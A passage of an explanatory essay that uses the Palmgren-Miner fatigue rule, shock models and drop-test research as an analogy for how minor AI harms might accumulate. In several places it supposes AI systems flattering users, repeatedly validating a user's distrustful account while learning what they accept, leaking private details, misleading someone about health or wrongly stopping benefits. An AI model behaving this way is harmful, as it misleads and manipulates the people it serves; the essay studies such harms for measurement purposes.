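# The Palmgren-Miner fatigue rule as a model for accumulating minor AI harms

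## The rule and the question about AI harms

Engineers use the Palmgren-Miner rule to predict when a part will break under many loads, each too weak to break it alone. For each load level, the engineer divides the number of loads the part has carried at that level by the number that would break it. Under the rule, the part fails when these fractions add up to one. Arvid Palmgren, an engineer at a Swedish bearing company, published it for ball bearings in 1924, and the American Milton Miner published it for an aluminium alloy in 1945.

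Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) are similarly small. A chatbot flatters a user who needed an honest answer, or a screening tool leans slightly against one group of applicants, and nobody reports it because each case is so minor. Such harms may or may not add up to something serious in one person or institution. The Palmgren-Miner rule suggests a precise version of the question: could someone assign each minor harm a fraction, add the fractions, and tell from the total how close a bad outcome is?

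### Fatigue and the S-N curve

Schijve (2003), in *Fatigue of structures and materials in the 20th century*, describes fatigue as fracture after many load cycles, where a single load of the same size would do no harm. A load cycle is one rise and fall of the force on a part. A railway axle goes through one with every turn, because the weight of the carriage bends the axle, stretching one side and squeezing the other, and the rotation makes the two sides change places.

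In 1842 a locomotive axle broke at Versailles and 60 people died. *A History of Fatigue* (Schütz, 1996) mentions this among many similar railway accidents of those years. The broken parts puzzled engineers because the metal showed no visible bending or stretching, and some supposed that its fibrous structure had turned crystalline.

In 1903 Ewing and Humfrey examined fatigued metal under a microscope and saw that fatigue starts as tiny cracks along slip bands, the narrow zones where layers of a crystal slide past each other. Schijve gives two reasons why the layers do not slide back exactly into place. The sliding hardens the metal, and it exposes fresh metal at the surface, which soon forms a thin oxide layer. So a load cycle can leave a lasting change in the metal even when the part looks unchanged. Around 1960 the electron microscope revealed striations, fine lines on the fracture surface.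 In a test by Ryder that mixed small and large loads, each load produced one striation, though not every material shows striations clearly.

August Wöhler, a Prussian railway engineer, tested axles and specimens for years and concluded in 1870 that a stress repeated many times can break a material even if it is below the material's static strength, which is the stress the material can withstand under a single steady load. Tests of this kind yield an S-N curve, which gives the number of cycles N that a material survives at each stress level S. Testers repeatedly load a specimen at a fixed stress until it breaks, record the number of cycles, and then do the same with new specimens at other stresses.

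Wöhler left his results in tables. In 1910 the American Basquin, working largely from those same tables, described the sloping part of the curve by a power law:

N = A × S⁻ᵏ

Here A and k are constants that testers measure for each material. With k = 5, halving the stress multiplies the life by 2⁵, or 32, so one load at full stress uses up as much of the part's life as 32 loads at half stress. Some metals have a fatigue limit, a stress below which the law does not hold and an undamaged specimen survives any number of equal cycles.

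### Adding up the fractions

Each point on an S-N curve belongs to loads of a single size, and real parts carry a mixture. The Palmgren-Miner rule deals with the mixture by turning each group of loads into a damage fraction, n/N, where n is the number of loads at one level and N the number that would cause failure at that level. The damage sum D is the total of these fractions:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + … = Σ nᵢ/Nᵢ

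The rule predicts failure at D = 1.

For example, a part might last 10,000 cycles under a severe load or 1,000,000 under a mild one. With k = 5, the mild stress would be about 40 percent of the severe stress. If the part has carried 4,000 severe cycles and 500,000 mild ones, its damage fractions are 4,000/10,000 = 0.4 and 500,000/1,000,000 = 0.5, so D = 0.9 and a tenth of its life remains. It can take another 1,000 severe cycles, 100,000 mild ones, or any mixture whose fractions add up to 0.1, such as 500 severe and 50,000 mild. eFatigue's *Damage Summation Technical Background*, a page for users of an online fatigue calculator, likewise explains that a part that has used half its life at one stress level has half left at any other.

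The arithmetic is this simple because the rule assumes that every load at a given level uses the same share of life, whether it comes first or last. It also assumes that a large load does not change how much damage later small loads do, and that damage never heals, so D can only rise. Real metals often violate these assumptions, sometimes enough to make the prediction badly wrong.

*Survival probability of structures under fatigue* (2024) writes the sum one cycle at a time, so loads do not have to be grouped by severity. Each cycle adds 1/N(S), where S is the severity of that cycle. This form suits a stream of unlike events better than the grouped one.

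The same work also gives the rule a statistical reading. Specimens of one metal differ, so testers can draw an S-N curve for a chosen probability of failure, such as the curve at which 10 percent of specimens have broken. If an engineer takes N from that curve, D = 1 marks the point at which 10 percent of specimens will have failed under the mixed loads. Under mild mathematical assumptions, this holds for any sequence of severities. Applying the rule to people would require this reading, because people differ far more than aluminium specimens do. A forecast that a tenth of a population will reach some outcome is more plausible than a forecast of when any one person will.

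### Palmgren, Langer and Miner

Palmgren joined SKF, the Swedish bearing maker, in 1917. According to Inspectioneering (2023), a trade publication, he started out writing technical manuals, felt he lacked the detail he needed, and began doing his own experiments. He stated the rule in *The Service Life of Ball Bearings* (1924), a three-page article in a German engineering journal, because bearings in use carry varying loads. He also rated bearings by the life that nine in ten would reach. Schütz believes this was the first time anyone put a number on the chance of surviving fatigue. Palmgren gave no derivation of the rule, as *Mean stress effect on Gaßner curves interpreted as shifted Wöhler curves* (2019) points out.

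In 1937 another American, Langer, stated the rule again, also without deriving it. Schütz thinks Langer probably didn't know of Palmgren's paper. Langer divided the life of a part into two phases, one before a crack starts and one while it grows. Each phase had its own S-N curve and ended when its own damage sum reached one.

The first derivation came in 1945, when Miner, in *Cumulative Damage in Fatigue*, tied damage to the net work that a specimen absorbs. Suppose that a specimen fails once it has absorbed a total amount of work W, and that W is the same at every stress level. If N₁ equal cycles bring it to failure, each of them absorbs W/N₁, and n₁ such cycles absorb W × n₁/N₁. The work from all the stress levels together must reach W at failure:

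W × n₁/N₁ + W × n₂/N₂ + … = W

Dividing by W gives the rule. The argument assumes that W is fixed and that equal cycles contribute equal shares of work, and neither assumption is obvious. A material that can absorb more work in small doses than in large ones would have a different W at each stress level, and the fractions would no longer add up to one.

Miner was also the first to check the rule by experiment. In 22 tests on aluminium with mixed loads, the damage sum at failure averaged about 1.0, as the rule predicts, and ranged from 0.61 to 1.45. Part of that spread would have appeared even under a perfect rule, because specimens of the same metal break after different numbers of load cycles even when the loads are identical. Miner concluded that the method allowed a simple and conservative analysis, although the specimen with a sum of 0.61 failed well before the rule predicted. Schütz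 credits him for testing the idea at all but calls the tests unsuitable.

He attached conditions to his result. It applied to one alloy, and failure meant the first crack rather than the final break. It also required that the metal not work-harden, or grow stronger as the loads deformed it, and that no stress be below the one that causes failure at 10 million cycles. Schütz remarks that these restrictions would have ruled out any practical use of the rule if later engineers, including Miner, had observed them.

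The last condition matters most for a count of minor AI harms, which would consist almost entirely of weak loads. Miner excluded very weak loads, so his 22 tests don't show whether they add up in the same way. The work-hardening condition also has a human counterpart. A person who catches a chatbot in a small error may become more careful, so that the next small error does less harm.

Engineers still use the rule despite these problems. Hectors and De Waele (2021), in *Cumulative Damage and Life Prediction Models for High-Cycle Fatigue of Metals*, call it the industry standard for fatigue design and list European, British and offshore standards for steel structures that adopt it. They attribute its success to its simplicity. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025) treats the damage from each stress cycle as independent and additive,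 then counts whole flights, so that D is the number of flights divided by the number that would cause failure. The unit in the sum can therefore be a group of loads, provided the groups are similar. For an AI system, a day of use might be a better unit than a single answer.

### What would stand for the load, the specimen and the fracture

The alarm threshold for AI harms is the severity at which people have decided that someone must report an event or act on it. A sub-threshold harm is a real harm below that severity. In metal fatigue, the threshold that matters is the failure threshold, the severity at which a single load causes failure by itself. The failure threshold is a property of the part, whereas people choose the alarm threshold, and they may have known nothing about how much damage sub-threshold harms do.

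Something also has to take the place of the specimen. The bearer is the person, group or institution in which harm accumulates. The whole transfer then looks like this:

| Metal fatigue | Count of AI harms | What someone must settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Load cycle | Harmful event: one sub-threshold harm from an AI system | Where one event stops and the next begins |
| Stress S | Severity of the event | A scale that can hold unlike harms |
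| Specimen | Bearer | Whose total the count describes |
| S-N curve | Severity weighting: how many events of each severity lead to the outcome | Records of bearers that reached the outcome |
| Fracture, or a first crack | A defined bad outcome | An outcome that an observer can recognise and date |
| Damage sum D | Running total for one bearer | Whether the total can fall |

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives an example that shows how the entries might be filled. A person repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading of events and breaks none of the system's rules. Over many sessions, the assistant keeps validating the same account and learns which explanations the person accepts. The harmful event would be one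 such reply, and the bearer would be the user. The bad outcome is harder to name, but it might be the loss of a friendship or a measured drop in the user's willingness to consider another view. The paper presents the case as an illustration, without evidence that it occurs in every system.

They do insist that anyone alleging such harm specify an adverse outcome and examine how AI use relates to it, because a change in a user is often one the user wanted. Studies of AI companions, for instance, report brief reductions in loneliness after use. The rule strictly requires a defined outcome, because without one there is no N and so no fractions to add.

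Li and colleagues also warn against inferring that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample of its outputs contained nothing unacceptable. A similar inference would have failed for the axles Wöhler studied. An engineer who checked every load against an axle's static strength would have passed them all, and the axle would still have broken.

The severity weighting decides how much minor harms matter. Suppose that Basquin's law held for harms, so that the damage from an event was proportional to its severity raised to the power k, and that one institution suffered a single serious event and a million events of a tenth of that severity. With k = 1, the minor events together would do 100,000 times as much damage as the serious one. With k = 5 they would do 10 times as much, and with k = 7 only a tenth as much. Whether small harms add up to something large therefore depends partly on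 k, which nobody can determine from the harms themselves.

Unlike stress, severity of harm has no physical unit, so the value of k would depend on the scale chosen. The sum itself is calculated using N, the number of events of a given severity that a person or institution can take before the outcome occurs. Engineers find N by breaking specimens, but for people and institutions, researchers would have to find it in records of cases that had already gone wrong.

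### The nearest published work

As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply the Palmgren-Miner rule to harms from AI. The closest work is *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026), which uses the mechanics of creep (slow deformation under a steady load), fatigue and corrosion to describe science as an institution. Sobkowicz suspects that science's growing output may hide a decline in discovery, replication and public trust.

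His model follows a damage variable ω, which runs from 0 for intact material to 1 for rupture. As damage grows, less material is left to carry the load σ, so the effective stress rises to σ/(1 − ω). Damage then grows at the rate

C × (σ/(1 − ω))^ν

where C and ν are constants. The more damage there already is, the faster it grows.

For a single kind of damage, this is compatible with a rule in which equal loads always use equal shares of life. Under a constant load, the equation gives a lifetime proportional to σ^(−ν), which is Basquin's law with time in place of cycles. If the load changes, the fractions of lifetime spent at each level still add up to one at rupture. Only the loss of material accelerates. With ν = 4, only about 13 percent of the cross-section is gone when half of the life has been used. D measures life used up, so a bearer at D = 0.5 could look almost untouched.

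Sobkowicz thinks a model of science needs to include corrosion, which does damage even without a load, and several kinds of damage that speed each other up. With these included, the damage fractions can no longer simply be added. He also allows for an adversary who attacks the weakest spot. He fits none of this to data and writes that the warning indicators he wants do not exist yet. He says little about AI, mentioning machine-generated text as one sign of a polluted research literature. Still, if corrosion and interacting damage are needed to describe science, they are probably needed for other institutions too, and a simple sum would then give a wrong estimate of their remaining life.

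Li and colleagues, writing about AI, describe accumulation as "more than a count of small failures". Repeating an answer can make it more credible, so the tenth repetition may have more effect than the first. A request for personal information becomes more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant, so the same events in a different order can have different consequences. Details that a user shares in separate tasks can reveal more together than individually.

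The position paper proposes these as mechanisms to investigate and doesn't measure how large their effects are, so a simple sum could still be useful despite being wrong in detail, as it often is for steel. The paper also observes that a later reply can correct an earlier mistake or weaken a harmful pattern. This is harder to reconcile with the Palmgren-Miner rule, which has no term that reduces D.

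## Repeated shocks that are each too weak to break a product

An AI harm that nobody has to report may be too small to leave any lasting effect, or it may leave a small one that later harms add to. The damage threshold, rather than the alarm threshold, separates these cases. It is the severity below which a single load leaves no lasting change, and it is usually lower than the failure threshold.

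Suppose a part inside a parcel bends slightly in any fall of more than half a metre and breaks in a fall of two metres. The courier asks staff to log every fall of more than one metre. Falls of 20 centimetres do no damage, however many there are, but enough falls of 70 centimetres will break the part, and none of them will be logged. If the courier raised the logging height to three metres, a single unlogged fall could break it.

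"Sub-threshold" can therefore mean three things. A load below the damage threshold is harmless however often it is repeated, while a load below the failure threshold will not break an undamaged part if applied once. A load below the alarm threshold is one that nobody has to record. Sub-threshold AI harms are those below the alarm threshold, so a harm can be sub-threshold whether or not it accumulates.

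The Palmgren-Miner rule is useful only for harms between the damage threshold and the failure threshold. If the alarm threshold for some AI harm were below the damage threshold, every unreported harm would fade and D would stay at zero. If it were above the failure threshold, a single unreported event could cause the bad outcome, and lowering the alarm threshold would help more than counting events. Laws on AI incidents set only the alarm threshold. The other two depend on the bearer, and someone has to measure them, as packaging engineers do for products.

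### The damage boundary curve

Packaging engineers need to know how severe a shock a product can take so they can choose enough cushioning. They describe a shock by its peak acceleration and its velocity change. Peak acceleration, measured in multiples of gravity (g), is the fastest rate at which the product's speed changes. Velocity change, often measured in inches per second, is the total change in speed, including any rebound.

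A shock breaks a product only if its velocity change and its acceleration each exceed a critical value. A very short blow can end before a fragile part inside has moved far, and a long, soft stop can remove a lot of speed without straining the part. The damage boundary curve plots velocity change against acceleration and marks off the region where both are high enough to break the product.

The theory treats the fragile part as a small weight on a spring inside a heavy frame. In *Effect of Multiple Drops on the Damage Boundary Curve*, a master's thesis at Michigan State University, Singh (1983) derives the critical values from the acceleration a that would break the part and its natural frequency f, the rate at which it vibrates freely.

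critical velocity change = a / (2πf)

critical acceleration = a / 2

Dividing by two allows for the worst shape of shock, in which the acceleration starts suddenly and then stays constant. The spring overshoots, and the part undergoes up to twice the frame's acceleration.

Neither formula has a term for the number of earlier shocks. In the theory, a part that has not broken is as good as new. The damage threshold and the failure threshold are then the same, so a shock either breaks the product or does not damage it at all.

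The test procedure relies on this assumption. An engineer clamps the product to the table of a shock machine and gives it shocks of increasing velocity change until it breaks. The level just before the break becomes the critical velocity change. The engineer then tests a new specimen the same way with shocks of increasing acceleration. Each specimen has usually taken several weaker shocks before the one that breaks it. If those did some damage, the result understates what a fresh product can take in one shock, but it still doesn't show that a product can survive many shocks just below the curve.

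Companies still test products this way. ASTM International's *Standard Test Methods for Mechanical-Shock Fragility of Products, Using Shock Machines* (reapproved in 2023) provide data for choosing cushioning or changing a product's design. *Product Fragility Analysis Made Easy* (2020), a guide from the testing company WESTPAK, says that repeated shocks make products fail earlier but that the procedure never seriously examines this effect. It adds that a standard for repeated shocks exists but that engineers rarely use it.

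### Light bulbs and bricks

Singh suspected that each drop weakens a product a little, as it does cushioning foam. Foam protects less well after each drop, so its makers already published separate curves for first and repeated impacts.

The first trial modeled products with bolted or riveted parts, using a steel shaft held at the top of a slot by two bolts. The shaft counted as damaged once it had slid to the bottom. One drop of the test table from 30 inches did this, and so did eight to ten drops from 10 inches. The smaller drops thus took about three times as much total height, and so energy, to do the same damage. In Basquin's law, this corresponds to a k of about 2 if severity means drop height, or about 4 if it means impact speed, because drop height is proportional to the square of impact speed.

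Singh then tested 60-watt light bulbs from a single lot, and cement bricks. Singh dropped each specimen repeatedly at one severity until the filament broke or the brick split in half.

| Specimens | Higher severity | Mean drops to failure | Lower severity | Mean drops to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulbs, by velocity change | 270 in/s | 1.5 | 212 in/s | 7.5 |
| Light bulbs, by acceleration | 370 g | 1.7 | 180 g | 17.0 |
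| Cement bricks, by velocity change | 130 in/s | 1.1 | 98 in/s | 6.9 |
| Cement bricks, by acceleration | 235 g | 1.2 | 190 g | 6.4 |

Seven of the 11 bulbs tested at a velocity change of 270 inches per second (about 7 metres per second) broke on the first drop. At 212 inches per second, none of another 11 broke before the fourth drop, and the toughest lasted ten. Cutting the velocity change by about a fifth made the bulbs last nearly five times as long. The filaments stretched with each drop until they broke. Singh attributes the final split in the bricks to small cracks that spread a little each time. The thesis concludes that the whole damage boundary curve moves towards lower values as the number of drops rises, so anyone who publishes one should state how many drops it is based on.

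These tests show that damage accumulates, but not whether damage from different severities adds up, because each specimen was tested at only one severity. A useful follow-up test would need severities at which specimens survive dozens of drops. If each bulb instead got four drops at 212 inches per second, about half its expected life, and then more at 270, a count of whole drops could hardly show whether the damage adds up, because a single drop at 270 uses about two thirds of an average bulb's life.

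### Between bending and breaking

The bricks are surprising because engineers would normally call them brittle. Daum (1999), in *Shock Response Spectrum and Fatigue Damage*, a doctoral dissertation from the same university, notes this and explains the usual distinction with the example of a rubber ball thrown at a window and at an aluminium garage door. The window shows no effect, no matter how many times the ball hits it, until one throw is hard enough to break it, while the door gets a small dent from the first throw that grows with each later throw.

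The damage boundary curve treats every product like the window. Daum wanted a model that also covered ductile products, which deform like the door, so he gave the fragile part two limits. Up to the elastic limit x₀ it springs back completely. Beyond x₀ it keeps some of the deformation, and at the break point x₁ it fails. A shock that deforms the part to a point z between these limits adds a damage fraction of

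(z − x₀) / (x₁ − x₀)

If a part has an elastic limit of 2 millimetres and a break point of 10, a shock that deforms it to 4 millimetres uses a quarter of its life, and the fourth such shock breaks it. Daum adds the fractions by the Palmgren-Miner rule. The elastic limit corresponds to the damage threshold and the break point to the failure threshold. In a brittle part the two thresholds coincide, so damage cannot accumulate.

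For short, sharp shocks the model gives a simple relation between drop height h and the number of drops N that cause failure:

h = A + B/N

A and B are constants that Daum found by testing. When N is very large, h approaches A, so A is the damage threshold expressed as a height. When N is 1, h is A + B, the failure threshold. Under this relation, each drop uses (h − A)/B of the part's life, so only the height above A does damage. Small steel plates had a damage threshold of about 17 inches and a failure threshold of about 83, while a hardware-store spring's thresholds were much closer together, at 20 and 33. Daum calculated the failure thresholds from weaker drops rather than observing them directly. He also had to decide what counted as failure for the plates and the spring, and chose a fixed amount of permanent bending.

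Near the damage threshold, a small difference in severity greatly changes how many shocks a product can survive. By Daum's constants, a steel plate would last 66 drops from 18.2 inches but only 33 from 19.2 inches. Rating the severity of weak AI harms could be difficult for the same reason, since a slight error near the threshold might double the estimate of life used or wrongly reduce it to zero.

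Daum checked the model by finding its constants on a shock machine and then dropping products in cushioned boxes, which produces a shock of a very different shape. He tested acrylic beams with a weight at one end and the sheet metal on the underside of laser printers.

| Product | Drop height | Specimens | Predicted mean drops to failure | Observed mean drops to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrylic beams | 24 inches | 30 | 8.7 | 7.9 |
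| Acrylic beams | 26 inches | 30 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Acrylic beams | 30 inches | 30 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Printer sheet metal | 30 inches | 5 | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| Printer sheet metal | 48 inches | 3 | 1.2 | 5.3 |

For the beams, every prediction was within one drop of the observed mean, but the formula's constants made no physical sense. They implied that a beam less than 7 inches long would bend more than 7 inches before breaking. When Daum bent some beams slowly, a typical one broke at about half an inch. He accepts this because his aim was to predict the number of drops. A formula can evidently do that for one product without describing how the product breaks.

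For the printers, the model predicted failure four to five times too early. Daum tested only a few of them, and he suspects that the sheet metal, with a circuit board attached, moved like many springs instead of one. His sensor may also have recorded the wrong shock because it sat on a flexible wooden base. People and institutions are more complicated than a printer, so a severity weighting fitted to one kind of AI exposure could be badly wrong for another.

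Daum, like Singh, subjected each specimen to shocks of only one severity. He suggests calculating the percentage of damage from each of several different shocks and adding the percentages, but leaves testing this to future work.

### The fatigue limit and existing cracks

A metal's fatigue limit resembles a damage threshold: stress cycles below it don't break an undamaged specimen. Some metals, including aluminium and copper, have no clear limit. Even for steel, the limit depends partly on how long testers are willing to wait. Schijve notes that they have to stop at some point, perhaps after 10 million cycles, and a stress that has broken no specimen by then might still break one later.

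Schijve explains that microscopic cracks can start at stresses just below the fatigue limit and then stop growing, for instance at the boundary between two crystal grains. A specimen that survives can therefore still contain small cracks, and the limit is better understood as the stress needed to start a crack and keep it growing.

Once a load above the limit has started a crack, later cycles below the limit can lengthen it. Paolino and Cavatorta (2014), in *On the application of the stochastic approach in predicting fatigue reliability*, therefore warn that counting those cycles as zero damage overestimates the life of a part under mixed loads. Miner had avoided this problem by excluding low stresses.

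A remedy from Haibach, which Paolino and Cavatorta adopt, extends the S-N curve below the fatigue limit. Weak cycles then do some damage, but less than Basquin's law would give if it simply continued downwards. If S_L is the fatigue limit and N_L the number of cycles at which the sloping part of the curve reaches it, then for any lower stress S

N = N_L × (S_L / S)²ᵏ⁻¹

The exponent changes from k for strong loads to 2k − 1 for weak ones. The European steel curve in *Survival probability of structures under fatigue* follows this pattern, with exponents of 3 and 5.

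How weak cycles are counted can decide whether the rule predicts failure. Suppose a part is made of a metal with k = 5 and N_L = 1 million, and has carried a few loads above the limit and 256 million cycles at half the limit. If cycles below the limit are ignored, the weak ones add nothing to D. Under Haibach's extension, N at half the limit is 2⁹ × 1 million, or 512 million, and they add 0.5. If Basquin's law continues unchanged below the limit, N is 2⁵ × 1 million, or 32 million, and they add 8, so the part should already have broken.

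A count of unreported AI harms would depend just as much on this choice. Data on severe incidents could not show which of the three treatments is right, because they all give the same result above the limit.

An earlier serious harm might correspond to the crack. After a chatbot has badly misled someone about their health, later small errors that would not affect another user might hurt them. Paolino and Cavatorta also let the fatigue limit vary between specimens, following a bell curve. If damage thresholds vary among people too, the same minor harm could accumulate in one person but not in another.

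### One severe shock or a running total

Products in use don't receive shocks on a schedule. Reliability theory, the mathematics of how long things last, deals with shocks that come at random times. Esary and Marshall (1973), in *Shock Models and Wear Processes*, a paper they wrote with Frank Proschan, studied how the chance of surviving a given number of shocks determines the chance of surviving a given length of time. If shocks arrive independently at an average rate λ, and Pₖ is the probability of surviving the first k of them, the probability of surviving to time t is

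R(t) = Σ Pₖ × e^(−λt) (λt)ᵏ / k!

Everything after Pₖ is the probability that exactly k shocks have arrived by time t. The formula multiplies this probability by Pₖ, the chance of surviving k shocks, and adds the results for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

What goes into Pₖ depends on how the item fails. Graham (1986), in *Some Shock Models in Reliability Theory*, describes two possibilities. In an extreme-shock model, an item fails when one shock exceeds the failure threshold, and earlier shocks don't matter. If each shock has the same chance p of being that severe, Pₖ = (1 − p)ᵏ and the formula reduces to

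R(t) = e^(−pλt)

The failure rate, or the chance that a surviving item fails in the next short period, is then constant, so an old item is as safe as a new one. In a cumulative-shock model, Pₖ is instead the probability that the total damage from k shocks is still below a breaking threshold. In the simplest case, every shock does the same damage, so the item fails after a fixed number of shocks.

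The two models can give the same average lifetime but very different chances of failure at a given age. Suppose one shock arrives per week on average. The average life is ten weeks if each shock has a one-in-ten chance of being fatal, as in the extreme-shock model, or if the tenth shock is always fatal, as in the cumulative-shock model. In the extreme-shock model, an item has a 39 percent chance of failing within the next five weeks, whether it is new or has already survived ten weeks. In the cumulative-shock model, that chance is 3 percent for a new item and 85 percent for one that has survived ten weeks.

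Singh's bulbs fit the cumulative-shock model much better. At 180 g they broke after 13 to 22 drops, with a mean of 17. If every drop had the same one-in-17 chance of breaking a bulb, the chance of all seven surviving the first 12 drops would be about 0.6 percent.

*On a terminating shock process with independent wear increments* (Cha and Finkelstein, 2009) combines the two models for items that face both risks, so that a shock can be fatal at once or add to the wear from earlier ones. Graham also discusses models in which an item recovers between shocks, and counts a repair as negative damage. Shock models can therefore include recovery, although the Palmgren-Miner rule does not.

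The difference in timing suggests a test for AI harms. The rate of bad outcomes should be higher among people with longer exposure if minor harms accumulate, and flat if the outcomes come from single severe events.

A constant failure rate would not rule out accumulation, however. Esary and Marshall (1973), in *Families of Components, and Systems, Exposed to a Compound Poisson Damage Process*, let the breaking threshold vary from item to item. If the thresholds follow an exponential distribution, with many fragile items and fewer and fewer tough ones, accumulating damage produces exactly the same constant failure rate as an extreme-shock model. Damage brings each surviving item closer to its threshold, but the fragile items fail first and leave a tougher group behind, which cancels the effect.

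Esary and Marshall also cite a theorem for a wider class of thresholds. If the average failure rate of the thresholds never falls as damage grows, the average failure rate over time never falls either. The exponential distribution is the borderline case, in which both stay constant. It therefore matters how people's tolerance for minor AI harms varies, and records of when they reached a bad outcome may not reveal this.

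Counting harmful events instead of weeks would not solve the problem, because with exponential thresholds the number of shocks to failure also has the same distribution as in an extreme-shock model. Investigators would have to measure the bearers themselves before any of them reached the outcome. This was possible with the light bulbs because the filaments visibly stretched before they broke.

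## When damage fractions add up and when they do not

Singh and Daum showed that damage from repeated shocks can accumulate, but each of their specimens received shocks of only one severity. Testing whether damage from different severities adds up requires changing the severity partway through. Fatigue researchers have run many such tests on metals. They load a specimen at one stress for part of its life, switch to another until it breaks, and add the two damage fractions. The sum is often well above or below one.

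A common explanation is that fatigue damage isn't linear. That can mean that any of four claims is false:

- Damage grows in proportion to the number of loads.
- The order of the loads does not matter.
- Loads do not interact, so an earlier load does not change how a later one works.
- Damage never reverses.

The Palmgren-Miner rule can survive without proportional growth, but it needs the other three.

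### Damage that speeds up

A fatigue crack usually grows slowly at first and quickly near the end, so damage is rarely proportional to the number of loads. Let ω again stand for the damage, which reaches 1 at failure. It could be the length of a crack as a share of its length when the part breaks. Suppose that ω follows the same rising curve f at every load level:

ω = f(n/N)

A part first takes n₁ loads at a level where its life is N₁, which brings the damage to f(n₁/N₁). The load then changes to a level where the life is N₂. The part is now in the same state as one that has taken some number m of loads at the new level, where

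f(m/N₂) = f(n₁/N₁)

Because f always rises, it reaches each value only once, so m/N₂ must equal n₁/N₁. The part can take N₂ − m more loads before it fails, and therefore

n₂/N₂ = 1 − n₁/N₁

The fractions add up to one, whatever the shape of f. The same step works at every later change of load, so the result holds for any number of levels in any order.

For example, let f be the cube of n/N. A part that has used half its life under severe loads has a damage of one eighth. Under mild loads, a damage of one eighth also means that half the life is used, so half remains. Schijve remarks that researchers who proposed non-linear damage curves did not always realise that such a curve still gives the Palmgren-Miner rule. Manson and Halford write in *Re-examination of Cumulative Fatigue Damage Analysis* that the curve can even have kinks, as long as the curves for all load levels coincide when n is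 divided by N.

A hypothetical analogy for AI harms is a trainee who lets an AI assistant draft every report. The trainee's skill might hardly change for months and then decline quickly. One could still count drafts to predict when the skill would be gone, provided that small and large drafting tasks wore it down along the same curve.

### Severe loads first or mild loads first

The rule fails when the curve itself changes with the load level. Richart and Newmark suggested in 1948 that it does, and Marco and Starkey later gave the curves a formula, which Hectors and De Waele describe:

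ω = (n/N)ˣ

The exponent x depends on the stress. If x were the same at every stress, the fractions would still add up to one. Marco and Starkey did not say how x varies, which made their model hard to use.

A formula for x came from Manson and Halford (1980), in *Practical Implementation of the Double Linear Damage Rule and Damage Curve Approach*. They fitted it to data on crack growth and made x proportional to N to the power 0.4. Under mild loads, which have a large N, damage therefore stays close to zero for most of the life and then rises steeply. For a part that takes n₁ loads at one level and then n₂ at another until it fails, their damage curve gives

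(n₁/N₁)^((N₁/N₂)^0.4) + n₂/N₂ = 1

Suppose a severe load breaks the part in 1,000 cycles and a mild one in 100,000, and the part uses half its life at whichever load comes first. If the severe load comes first, the exponent is (1,000/100,000)^0.4, or 0.158. Since 0.5^0.158 is 0.896, the part has only 0.104 of its life under the mild load left. If the mild load comes first, the exponent is (100,000/1,000)^0.4, or 6.31. Since 0.5^6.31 is 0.013, the part has 0.987 of its life under the severe load left.

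| Order | Cycles at the first level | Cycles left at the second level, Palmgren-Miner rule | Cycles left at the second level, damage curve | Damage sum at failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, then mild | 500 | 50,000 | about 10,400 | 0.60 |
| Mild, then severe | 50,000 | 500 | about 987 | 1.49 |

Manson and Halford tried exponents between 0.3 and 0.5 and found that the choice made no great difference. In this example, the sum when severe loads come first would be 0.66 with an exponent of 0.3 and 0.57 with 0.5.

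Dowling (1971), in *Fatigue Failure Predictions for Complicated Stress-Strain Histories*, gives a physical explanation for why the order of loads matters. Under severe loads, a part cracks early and the crack grows for most of the part's life, whereas under mild loads most of the life passes before a crack starts. Severe loads that come first therefore start a crack that the mild loads would have needed many cycles to start. When the mild loads come first, they only bring the part closer to a crack that the severe loads would have started almost at once.

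Dowling points out that one change from mild to severe loads cannot give a damage sum above two, because the part would fail on reaching its full life at either level, so neither fraction can exceed one. However, some metals that harden after deformation can reach sums well above two if testers raise the stress gradually from below the fatigue limit. Engineers call this coaxing, and Dowling expects it to have little effect when loads are irregular.

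Manson and Halford doubted the crack explanation. They examined specimens at the point where a crack should have started and found no measurable crack. The apparent starting point also depended on the next load, which had not yet been applied and so could not have affected when a crack started. For a load with a life of 1,000 cycles, the apparent starting point was about 200 cycles if the next load had a life of 10,000 cycles, and about 60 if it had a life of a million.

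They therefore dropped the physical interpretation and kept the arithmetic, which they called the double linear damage rule. It splits the life at each load level into two phases. The part fails once the damage fractions have added up to one in Phase I and then again in Phase II.

| Load | Whole life | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1,000 cycles | 111 cycles | 889 cycles |
| Mild | 100,000 cycles | 79,445 cycles | 20,555 cycles |

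Manson and Halford applied this to a part that receives the two loads in repeated blocks of 10 severe cycles and 1,000 mild ones. Every block uses 1 percent of the life at each level, so the Palmgren-Miner rule predicts failure after 50 blocks. Under the double linear rule, Phase I lasts 9.7 blocks and Phase II lasts 16.7, so the part fails after about 26 blocks, at a damage sum of only 0.53.

So mixing the loads thoroughly does not make the order effects cancel out. The 10 severe cycles in a block use 9 percent of Phase I but only about 1 percent of Phase II. The 1,000 mild cycles use about 1 percent of Phase I and 5 percent of Phase II. A regular mixture always includes some severe loads in Phase I and some mild loads in Phase II, when each kind does the most damage.

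Damage from two loads may not add up if they do damage in different ways, even if the material has the same life under each. Manson and Halford give the example of a nickel alloy. When it was heated and stretched at the same time, cracks formed along the boundaries between the metal and its hard carbide particles, but when heating and stretching alternated, the particles themselves broke. Manson and Halford doubted that half a life under one treatment and half a life under the other would add up to one full life.

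The order in which AI harms occur might also affect the total damage. An AI system might wrongly stop a family's benefits once and also make many small errors that each delay a payment by a few days. A family with savings can absorb the delays, but if the wrongful stop comes first and uses up the savings, the same delays could mean missed rent. The family would then be worse off than its damage sum implied. Combining different kinds of harm could also make the sum inaccurate. If either 1,000 flattering replies or 1,000 small privacy leaks would lead to the same bad outcome, 500 of each would not necessarily do so, even though their damage fractions add up to 1. Both examples are analogies with metal and don't show how often this happens.

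### Loads that change what later loads do

In Manson and Halford's damage curve, the effect of a load depends only on its severity and the damage already present. Loads interact when an earlier load changes something about the part other than its damage.

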